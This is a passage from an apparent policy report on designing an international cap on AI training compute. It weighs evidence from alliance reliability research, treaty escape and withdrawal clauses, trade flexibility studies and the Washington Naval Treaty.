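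Americans in these surveys judged promises to fight, not promises about AI. A compute cap is a promise of restraint, and a leader who breaks it can claim to be protecting the country from a rival. Voters might punish that less than an empty threat. The surveys also provide little evidence about governments that don't face competitive elections, which matters for any agreement with China. Respondents knew for certain that the president had broken the promise because they read it in the story they were given. Voters could compare a reported training run with the number in a permanent cap, but under the discretionary cap they would first have to decide whether their government had broken its word.

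## The record of military alliances

Military alliances show what real governments, unlike the imaginary one in Tomz and Weeks's surveys, did when called on to keep a promise that could mean going to war. They are also the largest body of evidence on promises between states. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project covers treaties formed between 1815 and 2018, and Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, calls it the most comprehensive data set of its kind. The treaties' written terms vary widely, and wars have tested enough of them for researchers to compare what allies promised with what they did.

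### Entrapment and abandonment

In 1984, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the central problem of alliance design. If a state firmly promises to defend an ally, the ally may take more risks and drag its protector into an unwanted war, which Snyder called *entrapment*. If the promise is loose, the ally fears *abandonment* and may look for another protector, while an enemy may gamble that no help will come.

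Suppose under a loose promise an enemy has a 20% chance of attacking the ally in the next ten years, and the ally has a 2% chance of provoking a war itself. A firm promise cuts the risk of an enemy attack to 10% but raises the risk of provocation to 15%, because the ally grows bolder. The total risk of war rises from about 22% to about 25%. If the firm promise covers only unprovoked attacks, the ally has no reason to grow bolder and the total falls to about 12%.

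A promise to defend an ally only against unprovoked attack works only if people can tell who started the war. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy limited their Triple Alliance of 1882 in this way. Benson (2011) points out in *Unpacking Alliances* that a member could stay out without breaking the treaty if it judged that its ally had provoked the conflict. Italy did so in August 1914, when it declared neutrality on the ground that Austria-Hungary was the aggressor.

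### What the treaties promise

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which created NATO, lets each member decide how to respond to an attack on another. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each member then takes "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The treaty defines the trigger much more tightly than the response, since Article 6 limits it to attacks in a defined area, mainly Europe, North America and the North Atlantic. The members have invoked Article 5 once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

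Most American bilateral defense treaties are similarly loose. They require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", without specifying how, how soon or on what scale. Storm traces this wording to President Eisenhower, who wanted to avoid overly restrictive commitments after the Second World War and the Korean War.

Other treaties limit which attacks oblige an ally to act. Britain's 1939 agreement with Poland covered aggression by a "European power", which a secret protocol identified as Germany. In the Southeast Asian alliance SEATO, the United States limited its duty to communist aggression, so the treaty did not require it to help Pakistan when Pakistan fought India in 1971. In the 1939 Pact of Steel, by contrast, Germany and Italy promised to fight alongside each other with all their forces in any war, whoever had started it.

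*Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2015) examines how often states limit what they promise their allies. It covers 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, excluding pure non-aggression pacts. In 171 of them (32%), the parties promised only to consult each other in a crisis. Another 260 contained a promise of defence, and in 116 of those (45%) the promise applied only to a certain adversary, place or kind of conflict.

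Alliances with a larger share of democracies were more likely to promise only consultation, and their defence pacts were more likely to contain limits. Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders avoid promises they might have to break because voters can easily remove a leader who breaks one. Leaders who know when they would be willing to fight can write those situations into the treaty, while leaders who don't know may prefer to keep the choice open. The result about limits is weaker, and it became less clear when Chiba and colleagues compared alliances that had at least one democratic member with those that had none.

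On this account, a democracy that insists on a narrow trigger for a compute cap may be negotiating in good faith, because it expects to be held to whatever it signs. Governments unsure how dangerous AI will become would probably lean towards the discretionary cap.

### How often allies kept their word

Researchers in the 1980s found that states joined their allies' wars about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that this count treats some kept promises as broken, such as when an ally promised only to stay neutral and did. They read the terms of each treaty, checked whether they applied to the war, and counted a promise as kept if the ally fought or stayed neutral as agreed. By this measure, allies kept 74.5% of their promises between 1816 and 1944.

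Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018) applied the same approach up to 2003 and found a much lower figure. Storm, who re-examined their data, reports that states kept 50% of all alliance commitments and 41% of defence pacts. Nearly all of the decline comes after the Second World War. Wars tested alliances 59 times between 1816 and 1944 and 43 times between 1945 and 2003. Allies kept their promises in only six of the later cases, while the totals imply that they did so in 36 of the earlier ones.

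| Estimate | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies from the 1980s | 1815–1965 | Any alliance, whatever it promised | About 25% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Defence, offence, neutrality and non-aggression, if the war met the treaty's terms | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–1944 | Defence pacts | 61% |
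| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts | 14% |

The 14% comes from a small number of related cases. When a war triggers several treaties, each counts separately. The Arab League's defence pact accounts for seven of the violations, and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 for three more. Another three come from the 1969 "Football War" between El Salvador and Honduras. Both countries belonged to all three alliances, so no other member could defend one of them without fighting the other.

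The threshold for helping is also high. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. Arms, money, intelligence and naval escorts do not count. Storm also found one probable error. Newer war data list New Zealand as having fought in Korea, which would turn one violation into a kept promise.

The most recent estimate comes from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), which uses updated data and several alternative coding rules. It concludes that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances that wars activated over two centuries. It too finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, and traces the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. Two-thirds is probably the best single estimate available, though it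 averages over very different kinds of promise.

### Why wars are a biased test

These statistics leave out alliances that deter every attacker. Suppose 80 out of 100 alliances are reliable and 20 are unreliable. Enemies attack 5% of the reliable ones, whose members help 95% of the time, and 50% of the unreliable ones, whose members help 20% of the time. That produces 14 wars, and allies help in about 41% of them. If enemies had attacked all 100 alliances, allies would have helped in 80% of the wars.

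Storm calculates that wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. No interstate war tested NATO in the later period, and only five of the 19 American defence alliances appear in the data.

A second bias partly offsets this one. Johnson and Wolford (2022) find in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* that adversaries start more disputes with members of unreliable alliances, but that those members tend to make concessions rather than risk war. Some of the weakest alliances therefore fail without appearing in the war data. The two biases need not cancel out, and nobody has measured their net effect.

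### The Taiwan crisis of 1958

One case shows how much depends on the coding. On 23 August 1958, Chinese forces began shelling Quemoy and Matsu, two Taiwanese-held island groups near the mainland. They fired almost 475,000 rounds at Quemoy in six weeks and killed 489 soldiers. The United States had a treaty to defend Taiwan, with the usual loose wording. It supplied missiles and heavy guns, escorted Taiwanese supply boats and drew up plans for nuclear strikes, but did not enter the fighting. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October, and Taiwan kept the islands.

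Berkemeier and Fuhrmann record this as a broken promise, although the United States seems to have kept it by the treaty's own wording, which required it only to "act". Storm concludes that the United States had a moral and possibly a legal duty to use force if necessary, but that the extent of the duty is far from clear. If historians with declassified documents can't settle whether a state kept a discretionary promise, its partners are unlikely to settle it during a crisis.

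The case also shows how an ally can manipulate a condition. American policy was to defend the islands only if this was necessary to defend Taiwan itself. By August 1958, Taiwan had helped to make that condition true by moving a third of its forces to the islands, so that losing them might have brought down the government. Drafters of a trigger for an AI agreement should ask whether the party that would benefit can set it off.

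### Which promises governments break

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, compared the alliance promises that states broke between 1816 and 1944 with those they kept. States whose power or policymaking process had changed since they signed were much more likely to break their promises. Major powers and non-democracies, which Leeds expected to lose less by reneging, were also much more likely to do so. Time inconsistency would predict the link between changed circumstances and broken promises.

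The finding that democracies are more reliable allies is open to question. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies appear reliable because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where wars seldom test their alliances. Chiba and colleagues' work on treaty design suggests that democracies may also keep more promises partly because they make easier ones.

Breaking a promise seems to damage a state's reputation. Chiba and colleagues cite two studies in which states that had violated alliances found it harder to form new ones. But the damage depends on other states' interests. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that other allies may welcome an act of disloyalty if they fear escalation more than they fear being abandoned themselves. Finke's proposal, which relies on reputation, would face the same difficulty, because countries that wanted access to better models might not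 punish the state that broke the cap to build them.

### Do conditions help an alliance to deter?

Most alliances are meant to prevent attacks, but researchers disagree about whether they do. Pooling all alliances is misleading, because a promise to join an ally's invasion and a promise to defend it should have opposite effects. In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Leeds separated alliances by type and found that between 1816 and 1944, states with defensive allies were less likely to become targets of a military dispute, while offensive and neutrality pacts were associated with more conflict.

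Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter?*, compared states before and after they formed defensive alliances and found little sign that the alliances prevented disputes. Leeds and Johnson replied that a credible alliance makes an attack more damaging to the attacker and less likely to succeed. The findings depend heavily on which comparison is used. States look for allies when they feel threatened, so disputes may increase after an alliance forms even if it prevents some of them. Comparing allied states with unallied ones avoids that problem, but the two groups may face different dangers for reasons the data do not capture.

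Benson's study is the most directly relevant to the form of a promise. He sorted 319 commitments made between 1816 and 2000 by purpose and by what would trigger them.

| What the allies promised | Number | Association with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Support in any war, including one that an ally starts | 33 | A member is 249% more likely to start a conflict |
| Force against a named state unless it meets a stated demand | 19 | None that Benson could detect |
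| Defence if an adversary attacks | 139 | An outsider is 18% less likely to start a conflict |
| Defence against a threat, including by striking first | 64 | No deterrence, and possibly more violence |
| Defence, with room to decide whether or how far to help | 64 | No deterrence of violent conflict |

Only the promises with an overt, observable trigger were associated with fewer attacks. They worked best when a major power protected a minor one. The promises that allow a first strike, which Benson calls "unconditional", rest on a vague condition, because each ally decides for itself what counts as a threat. Those in the last row, which he calls "probabilistic", include the American treaty with Taiwan and the Triple Alliance, whose members judged for themselves whether an attack was unprovoked. Both kinds leave the important judgement to the promiser, and in Benson's data neither prevented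 violence.

This fits the argument for precise triggers, but it is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. States choose the terms of their alliances. Leaders who sign a pact like the Pact of Steel may already be planning a war, and leaders who sign a pact authorising a first strike may do so because an attack looks imminent, as Britain and Poland did a week before Germany invaded. The 249% and the 18% therefore reflect both the effect of the wording and the reasons states chose it. The result for stated demands is weak evidence either way, because those pacts ended once the allies had achieved their aim and produced only 35 observations (a pair of states in a given year), compared with over 77,000 for the third row.

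NATO also doesn't fit Benson's averages well. Article 5 lets each member decide how far to help, yet NATO is the longest-lasting alliance in his data. Military preparations may create the commitment that the treaty's wording doesn't. According to Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015), a state whose alliance provides for close military coordination in peacetime is 23% less likely to become a target than one whose alliance provides for little. The United States has kept as many as 193,000 soldiers in Europe since 1945. Their presence ties its hands in Fearon's sense, because an attack on an ally would probably kill Americans too.

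Allies who depend on such deployments notice when they change. Engelsberg Ideas' *How America's allies can preserve the West* describes the shock in Warsaw when the United States unexpectedly cancelled a planned deployment of 4,000 troops to Poland in May 2026, although the text of Article 5 had not changed.

### How often allies drag each other into war

Kim (2011), in *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States*, argues that entrapment is rare, which would weaken one reason for keeping commitments vague. As Chiba and colleagues summarise his argument, a state with enough bargaining power can protect itself by specifying exactly when the alliance applies. Benson's later work argues instead that a state that fears entrapment should leave its promise ambiguous, so that the enemy worries about intervention and the ally can't rely on it. Precision and ambiguity are rival solutions to Snyder's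 dilemma, and both appear in real treaties.

Beckley, in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), found only five American conflicts since 1945 in which an ally might have pulled the United States in: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, Vietnam, Bosnia and Kosovo. Even these cases were far from clear-cut. He attributes the small number partly to loopholes in the treaties, and adds that allies often encouraged the United States to stay out of wars. According to a review of research on the Vietnam War in ISSF's *Article Review 112 on Divided Priorities*, allies often oppose their protector's wars because they fear that the fighting will leave it unable to defend them later.

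Beckley's list includes the Taiwan crisis of 1954, which Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count as a case of the United States breaking a promise. The same events can therefore be used as evidence of too much commitment or too little. His list also includes the crisis of 1995–96, but the defence treaty with Taiwan had ended in 1980, so no legal obligation drew the United States in.

The United States is unusual because few states have enough power to write loopholes into their allies' guarantees. Counting wars also misses slower entanglement, such as how American officials came to treat Quemoy as essential to Taiwan. But Beckley's evidence makes it harder to argue that binding promises routinely force strong states into disasters. Loose promises do not seem to shorten alliances, either. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, notes that American alliances formed after the Second World War have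 lasted more than 40 years on average, against fewer than ten for those that other states formed between 1815 and 1944. The Cold War and American power probably explain more of that difference than the wording of the treaties does.

### Trust and open-ended promises

Rathbun (2011) argues in *Before Hegemony* that trust makes people more willing to enter binding commitments, whereas most of this research treats a binding treaty as a remedy for distrust. He distinguishes trust in a particular partner, which rests on that partner's interests, from *generalised trust*, the belief that other people are mostly trustworthy. People with generalised trust worry less about exploitation, so they are more willing to accept open-ended commitments that bind them to many partners. Those without it want narrow terms, ways out, or no commitment.

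His evidence comes from American debates about international security organisations. Democrats under President Wilson supported the League of Nations and its general guarantee of every member's territory. Many Republicans objected to promising so much to so many countries, and some preferred a specific guarantee to France. Both parties faced the same strategic situation, so that alone can't explain why they wanted different forms of commitment. Generalised trust could explain the difference, but so could partisanship or disagreement about the powers of Congress, and these explanations are hard to separate using historical cases.

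If Rathbun is right, an unconditional and permanent cap would need the kind of trust that rival AI powers lack. Elections could also threaten it, because a less trusting party might inherit a promise it would never have made. A contingent promise needs less trust, because the partner's restraint can be one of its conditions, as in Reischmann's experiments. But it requires the states to have good information about each other.

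### From fighting for an ally to holding back

Allies promise to act against an outsider, whereas under the cap two rivals would promise each other not to do something inside buildings that the other can't see into. A state could break the cap for months before anyone noticed, while everyone knows within weeks when an ally fails to turn up for a war. Even though governments could not break their alliance promises in secret, researchers still disagree about which ones they broke over two centuries.

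Alliances are also tested less often than a cap on training runs would be. Many alliances never face a war, while parties to a cap would be tempted to break it whenever a developer could gain from a larger run. If a state resisted each temptation with a probability of two-thirds, it would have less than a 2% chance of resisting ten in a row. To have an even chance of resisting all ten, it would need to resist each one with a probability of about 93%. This calculation assumes that the temptations are independent, and most would be weaker than the temptation to stay out of a war. But it shows why the reliability of allies is a poor guide to whether states would comply with a cap.

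Non-aggression and neutrality pacts resemble the cap more than alliances do, because rivals sign them and promise inaction. Germany and the Soviet Union agreed in August 1939 not to attack each other for ten years, and Germany invaded in June 1941. The Soviet Union and Japan signed a five-year neutrality pact in April 1941 and kept it through most of the war, while each needed its forces elsewhere. In April 1945 the Soviet government announced that it would not renew the pact, and it attacked in August, eight months before the term ran out. In both cases the promise held only as long as it suited both sides, and neither the fixed term nor the notice period protected the victim.

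Leeds found that changes in power predict broken promises, which is more worrying for AI agreements than for most alliances. The balance of military power usually shifts over years or decades, whereas Finke puts the American lead in AI at around seven months. A cap that suited both states when they signed it could stop suiting one of them within a single model generation.

A cap might come with a promise that the two states will act together if a third country exceeds it, and the alliance record applies more directly to that promise. It would in effect be an alliance, with the usual risks of entrapment and abandonment. Benson's results favour a promise triggered by an observable event, such as a training run that both states' monitors have confirmed, over a general duty to respond to threats.

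NATO's example is less encouraging for the discretionary cap, which borrows the wording of Article 5 but has no equivalent of the troops, bases and joint planning that make Article 5 believable. Permanent inspectors or monitoring equipment in each state's data centres could help make the cap believable too. Without them, each state would have to rely solely on the other's judgement of what was necessary.

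## Statistical studies of treaty flexibility

Besides alliances, governments sign hundreds of agreements a year on investment, pollution, human rights and weapons, and political scientists have coded the clauses of many of them. The results show fairly clearly which forms of commitment governments choose. It is much harder to establish whether those forms restrain them, because governments also choose which treaties to join.

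### How Koremenos drew her sample

Until about 2000, most evidence on international cooperation came from case studies that researchers had picked to illustrate their theories. Koremenos's working paper *The Continent of International Law* (2009) describes a data set meant to avoid this kind of selection. She started with the United Nations Treaty Series, where UN members must register their agreements. It then held more than 50,000. She listed the agreements under the series' headings for economics, the environment, human rights and security, shuffled each list, and checked each agreement against five exclusion rules. The final sample contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004.

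At least two trained coders read each text independently and answered more than 500 questions about it. On average they disagreed on about 4% of the questions that called for a number or category. Different coders used the treaty's aims and historical background to judge what problem the parties faced, such as a temptation to cheat or uncertainty about the future. This separation matters because a coder who had just read an escape clause might infer from it that the parties were uncertain about the future.

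Two exclusions limit what the sample can show about AI. It omits informal agreements, so it can't show whether legally binding promises work better than political declarations. It also omits agreements too vague to contain any objective test of performance. The discretionary cap, under which each state does what it "deems necessary", might not have qualified for the sample.

### What governments write into treaties

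Koremenos's later book of the same title and its chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) give the following figures.

| Provision | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Fixed term | More than half; just over half in the environment, over 80% in economics |
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
| Escape clause | 19% |
| No fixed term, withdrawal clause or escape clause | About 6% (13 agreements) |
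| Monitoring | Just over half |
| Procedure for settling disputes | About half |

The permanent cap would be among the 6%. Most governments that want a promise to be believed set an end date, even though they might be expected to make the promise permanent.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined withdrawal more closely. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that 60% of the 142 treaties in their earlier, smaller sample had an exit clause. Human rights agreements nearly always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The usual notice period was twelve or six months, and some treaties also barred withdrawal for the first few years. Most exit clauses don't require a state to justify leaving. Helfer cautions that most treaties in the sample have only two parties, and that exit clauses seem more common in treaties with more parties.

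Some treaties are much harder to leave than others. Huikuri (2023) contrasts the International Monetary Fund, which a member may leave at any time, with the Energy Charter Treaty, which continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws. Huikuri relates the strictness of exit clauses in investment treaties to domestic uncertainty and to the commitment problem, a government's need to bind its successors.

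A long notice period may attract members as well as deter them. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods, perhaps because these protect each state against the others leaving suddenly. It also argues that states prefer exit clauses worded like those they have accepted before. This complicates Koremenos's view that governments tailor each clause to the problem at hand, since habit may explain some of their choices.

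### Uncertainty and fixed terms

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) used the sample to test when governments limit a treaty's duration. Coders rated uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change who gained from the agreement, or if it was very unclear how the agreement would work in practice.

Fixed terms were more common when uncertainty was high, as her learning model predicts. They were also more common when governments were more averse to risk, and less common when they were costly. The breakdown by subject is consistent with the link to uncertainty. In an early version of the sample, coders found high uncertainty in 80% of economic agreements but only 48% of environmental ones, and economic agreements are much more likely to have an end date.

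The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows why an end date can help. Exporting countries wanted quotas to raise the price of coffee. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, recounts that Brazil and Colombia hoped to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, refused to accept those shares forever. A limited term let both sides sign. They renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. The countries cooperated for about 25 years under this series of expiring agreements.

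The leading AI states might have a similar quarrel over a cap, but coffee quotas were easier to enforce, because importing countries policed them.

Governments may choose fixed terms for reasons other than uncertainty. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, object that Koremenos's approach leaves out earlier agreements between the same partners. Two governments with a record of successful treaties may need fewer safeguards in the next one. Governments may also set an end date to get a deal sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample, agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. This supports Fearon's argument that parties bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer, although difficult subjects might lead to both long talks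 and open-ended treaties.

Koremenos infers that treaty clauses matter because governments carefully fit them to the problem. This inference is reasonable but indirect. A government may draft an exit clause carefully to protect itself from the treaty, and the clause would then fit the problem without making any government more restrained.

### Why high compliance proves little

Suppose 100 states are considering a treaty that limits some dangerous activity. Fifty already plan to stay within the limit, and 50 plan to exceed it. The table compares a rigid treaty with one that has an escape clause and therefore attracts more of the states that plan to exceed the limit. In both cases, signers that plan to stay within the limit do so.

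| | Rigid treaty | Treaty with escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| Signers that planned to stay within the limit | 40 | 40 |
| Signers that planned to exceed it | 10 | 30 |
| States that the treaty restrains | 4 | 15 |
| Share of signers within the limit | 88% | 79% |

The rigid treaty has a higher compliance rate, but the flexible one restrains almost four times as many states. Comparing signers with non-signers can also mislead. Under the rigid treaty, 88% of signers stay within the limit, against 20% of the 50 states that stayed out. The treaty changed the behaviour of only 8% of its signers, but a researcher might credit it with the whole gap of 68 percentage points. The rest of the gap exists because cautious states were more likely to sign.

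Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that most of the treaties states comply with in the absence of punishment are shallow. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states generally comply with such treaties and had concluded that enforcement matters little. A deeper treaty offers larger gains from cooperation but usually also a larger temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. The good record of shallow treaties therefore doesn't show that a demanding AI cap would work without penalties.

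A treaty's effect is hard to separate from the motives of those who join, as a dispute over the International Monetary Fund's charter shows. Article VIII of the charter forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary trade, but lets each member decide when to accept the obligation. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) argued that governments tended to accept the article once they were willing and able to comply. When she adjusted for this, including for motives that researchers can't observe, most of the apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) then compared signers with non-signers that had been similar beforehand. Their paper, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, again found that the commitment affected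 governments' behavior.

Neither method settles the question. Matching similar countries works only if the researcher has measured everything important that separates signers from non-signers, and a government's private willingness to comply is likely to go unmeasured. Von Stein's method is meant to account for hidden motives, but it depends on assumptions about how they affect both signing and complying. Even if she is right, a treaty that only screens has some value, because other governments can learn from the signatures who intends to show restraint. That information could be enough to start cooperation in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

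### Evidence from trade that flexibility helps

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tried to address the selection problem directly. They studied antidumping laws, which let a government put extra duties on imports that foreign firms sell unusually cheaply. World Trade Organization rules permit such duties, so an antidumping law gives a member its main way to protect a struggling industry without breaking its commitments.

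States that join the WTO are also more likely to adopt antidumping laws, so cause and effect could run either way. Kucik and Reinhardt modelled this and found that states with such laws were significantly more likely to join, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. The two tariff results suggest that the escape clause did not attract members just by making membership undemanding.

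Evidence on tariffs in developing countries complicates this finding. Industry-level data from a group of these countries show no sign that using antidumping measures led to liberalisation, and in some countries the measures may have slowed it. The two results could both be correct, because the option of relief may make a government willing to promise lower tariffs, while using that option still increases protection in the industry concerned.

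Governments seem to reserve at least some of their escape measures for unusual events. An analysis published by VoxEU, an economics site, found that after a surge of a given size in an industry's imports, a government is more likely to raise a tariff if those imports are normally steady. Such a surge is more likely to be unexpected, so the pattern fits the theory that escape clauses keep agreements in force by letting governments respond to shocks.

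The theory also expects a state to incur a penalty when it escapes a commitment. *Seeking Escape* (Pelc 2009) found that governments had largely replaced compensation with justification in trade, so a government that wants relief now has to show that its circumstances are exceptional. In the terms of the two-state model, trade negotiators have moved from a price towards a trigger. Outsiders can often check a government's reasons in trade, because imports, prices and job losses appear in public statistics, but many of the reasons for exceeding a compute cap would be secret.

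Replacing payment with justification also gives more power to whoever judges the justification. *Legalization and Compliance* examines decisions from 1995 to 2015 by the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal. When the judges extended earlier rulings to new cases, governments were less likely to comply on time and took longer to comply. The paper attributes this to precedent removing flexibility that governments had deliberately written into the agreements. The Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019. An AI agreement that let a tribunal make the final decision on excuses could face similar resistance, especially if a ruling required a major power to stop a large training run.

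Trade limits can also be loose enough that governments don't need an escape clause. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) points out that most WTO members could raise their tariffs significantly without breaking their commitments, because their legal maximum is well above what they charge. Economists call this gap *binding overhang*. A country with a 30% maximum that charges 10% could triple its tariff and still comply. Some members have a lot of overhang and others have almost none. Governments don't collect as much flexibility as they can, because they must bargain to get it and may have to give something up to use it.

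### Renegotiation and exit

States sometimes want to change a promise rather than suspend it under an escape clause. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, studied treaties in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Many of these treaties let an investor take the host government to arbitration. Haftel and Thompson found that states were more likely to renegotiate after they had been involved in such cases, which taught them what their promises meant in law and in domestic politics.

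This supports the idea that governments learn about an agreement by living under it, though they learned from disputes rather than from the passage of time. A five-year cap has a review date fixed in advance, so the parties would need a way to reopen the terms early if important news, such as a dangerous test result, arrived in the second year. A government may also learn mainly that a treaty binds it more tightly than it expected, and renegotiate to loosen it.

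States rarely withdraw from large treaties. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, or about one for every three or four agreements, even though many of them have dozens of members. Exit clauses therefore don't usually cause treaties to collapse.

The count of exits is less reassuring about a cap. A treaty with 100 parties usually continues when one leaves, but a two-state agreement ends if either party leaves. States can also stop cooperating without withdrawing. Helfer lists several informal ways, including reinterpreting vague terms, withholding funds and no longer taking part in the treaty's activities. A state may also get better terms just by threatening to leave, which would not show up in a count of exits.

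### Whether legal form and enforcement make treaties effective

An American president can conclude an international agreement as a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which doesn't. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko found that treaties stayed in force longer and concluded that they signal a stronger commitment. Both forms bind the United States under international law, so the study compares two domestic procedures rather than binding and non-binding promises.

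Koremenos objects that Nyarko ignored how long each agreement was supposed to last. Among the 76 agreements in Koremenos's sample that include the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain subjects and to have a fixed term. Many would have expired on schedule, and Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a failure, which Koremenos compares to counting a patient's discharge from hospital as a death.

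A long duration doesn't show that a treaty is deep either. The convention against racial discrimination has no end date, but Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements, all of which expired, made the United States depart further from its normal conduct, because they involved a superpower committed to free markets in running a cartel. On this view, the five-year cap could be a deeper commitment than a permanent cap if it set a lower limit.

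The broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work is a review by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They collected 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 they considered strongest. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, maritime affairs and security mostly did not. Among the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make the less successful types of treaty more effective.

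The result about enforcement fits what Downs and colleagues argued, and it weakens the case for an AI agreement that relies on reputation alone. But the evidence is observational. Governments decide whether to accept enforcement, and those that do may already be more willing to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Negotiators may also add penalties where they expect the most cheating, which would make it look less effective. A meta-analysis can average out chance errors across studies, but not a bias that most of them share.

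Failing to detect an effect also does not show that there is none, and a security treaty may succeed by preventing change. If a cap prevented a race that would otherwise have begun, training runs might look much the same before and after it. To measure the cap's effect, a researcher would have to estimate how training runs would have changed without it.

Enforcement is difficult to measure from a treaty's text. Koremenos (2011) argues that states sometimes leave punishment out on purpose and rely on informal methods. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment provisions, while the coffee agreements specified theirs in great detail, so the detail of these provisions is a poor measure of how much governments care about an agreement. In her data, formal punishment clauses are much less common in security and environmental agreements than in economic ones. Powerful states may back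 some treaties that appear to lack enforcement.

### What the data imply for the example cap

A cap on AI compute would probably combine four problems that rarely occur together in Koremenos's data. Among the 25 security agreements in the early version of her sample, coders found high uncertainty about future conditions in 68%, a temptation to cheat in 24%, difficulty in observing the other side's actions in 8%, and a commitment problem in none. Researchers therefore cannot look up how similar treaties fared and have to rely on results from trade and investment agreements instead.

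With that caution, the five-year cap is the most conventional of the four. Governments usually choose a fixed term when they are this uncertain, and doing so would probably shorten the talks. They would normally add a withdrawal clause with six or twelve months' notice. Monitoring by an international body would not be unusual either, since 63% of disarmament agreements provide for it, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. But these figures only show what negotiators tend to accept, and they may be accepting treaties that require little of them.

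The trade results offer some support for adding an escape clause to an AI agreement, because states with this kind of flexibility promised more and kept their tariffs lower. The support is weaker for an AI agreement than for another trade agreement, because a training run is much easier to hide than a tariff. Kucik and Reinhardt also studied states joining an existing organisation, not two powers creating a new agreement.

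Binding overhang is a particular danger for the permanent and five-year caps. Suppose that when the two states sign, their developers plan runs no larger than 0.5C in the first year, 0.8C in the second and 3C in the third. Inspectors could not tell from two years of perfect compliance whether the cap restrains anyone, and the first real test would come in the third year. To recognise that test, they would need to know what the developers had planned before the negotiations began. Each government would have a reason to exaggerate those plans to make ordinary business decisions look like concessions.

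## Case histories from arms control and environmental treaties

The history of a single agreement can show why a particular government stayed or left, which averages over hundreds of treaties can't. It can also show what strained the commitment, which clauses the parties used, and what they did once it no longer bound them. The arms control cases are the most similar to the cap, since rivals gave up weapons they might otherwise have built. The environmental treaties involved less military rivalry, but one of them is the best-known example of limits that tightened as knowledge improved.

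### Fourteen years of limits on battleships

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in battleships (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The treaty let the United States and Britain each build up to 525,000 tons of replacement capital ships, the largest class of warship. Japan could build 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches, and the three largest navies had to scrap ships they had already built or started.

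The limits were precise, but the treaty left some room for judgement. A power could call a conference if it judged that changed circumstances affected its naval security. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations if it judged that the war affected its naval defence. The United States also had to arrange a conference after eight years to consider new technology.

Under Article XXIII, the Washington Naval Treaty would end on 31 December 1936 if any power gave notice at least two years earlier. Otherwise it would continue until two years after a power gave notice. Notice from one power would end the treaty for all five.

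Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its navy increasingly demanded equality with the American and British fleets. Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty in the last days of December 1934, just before the deadline. Time reported that the whole world had long expected the move. The treaty therefore ended on the earliest date its text allowed, a little over 13 years after it took effect in August 1923.

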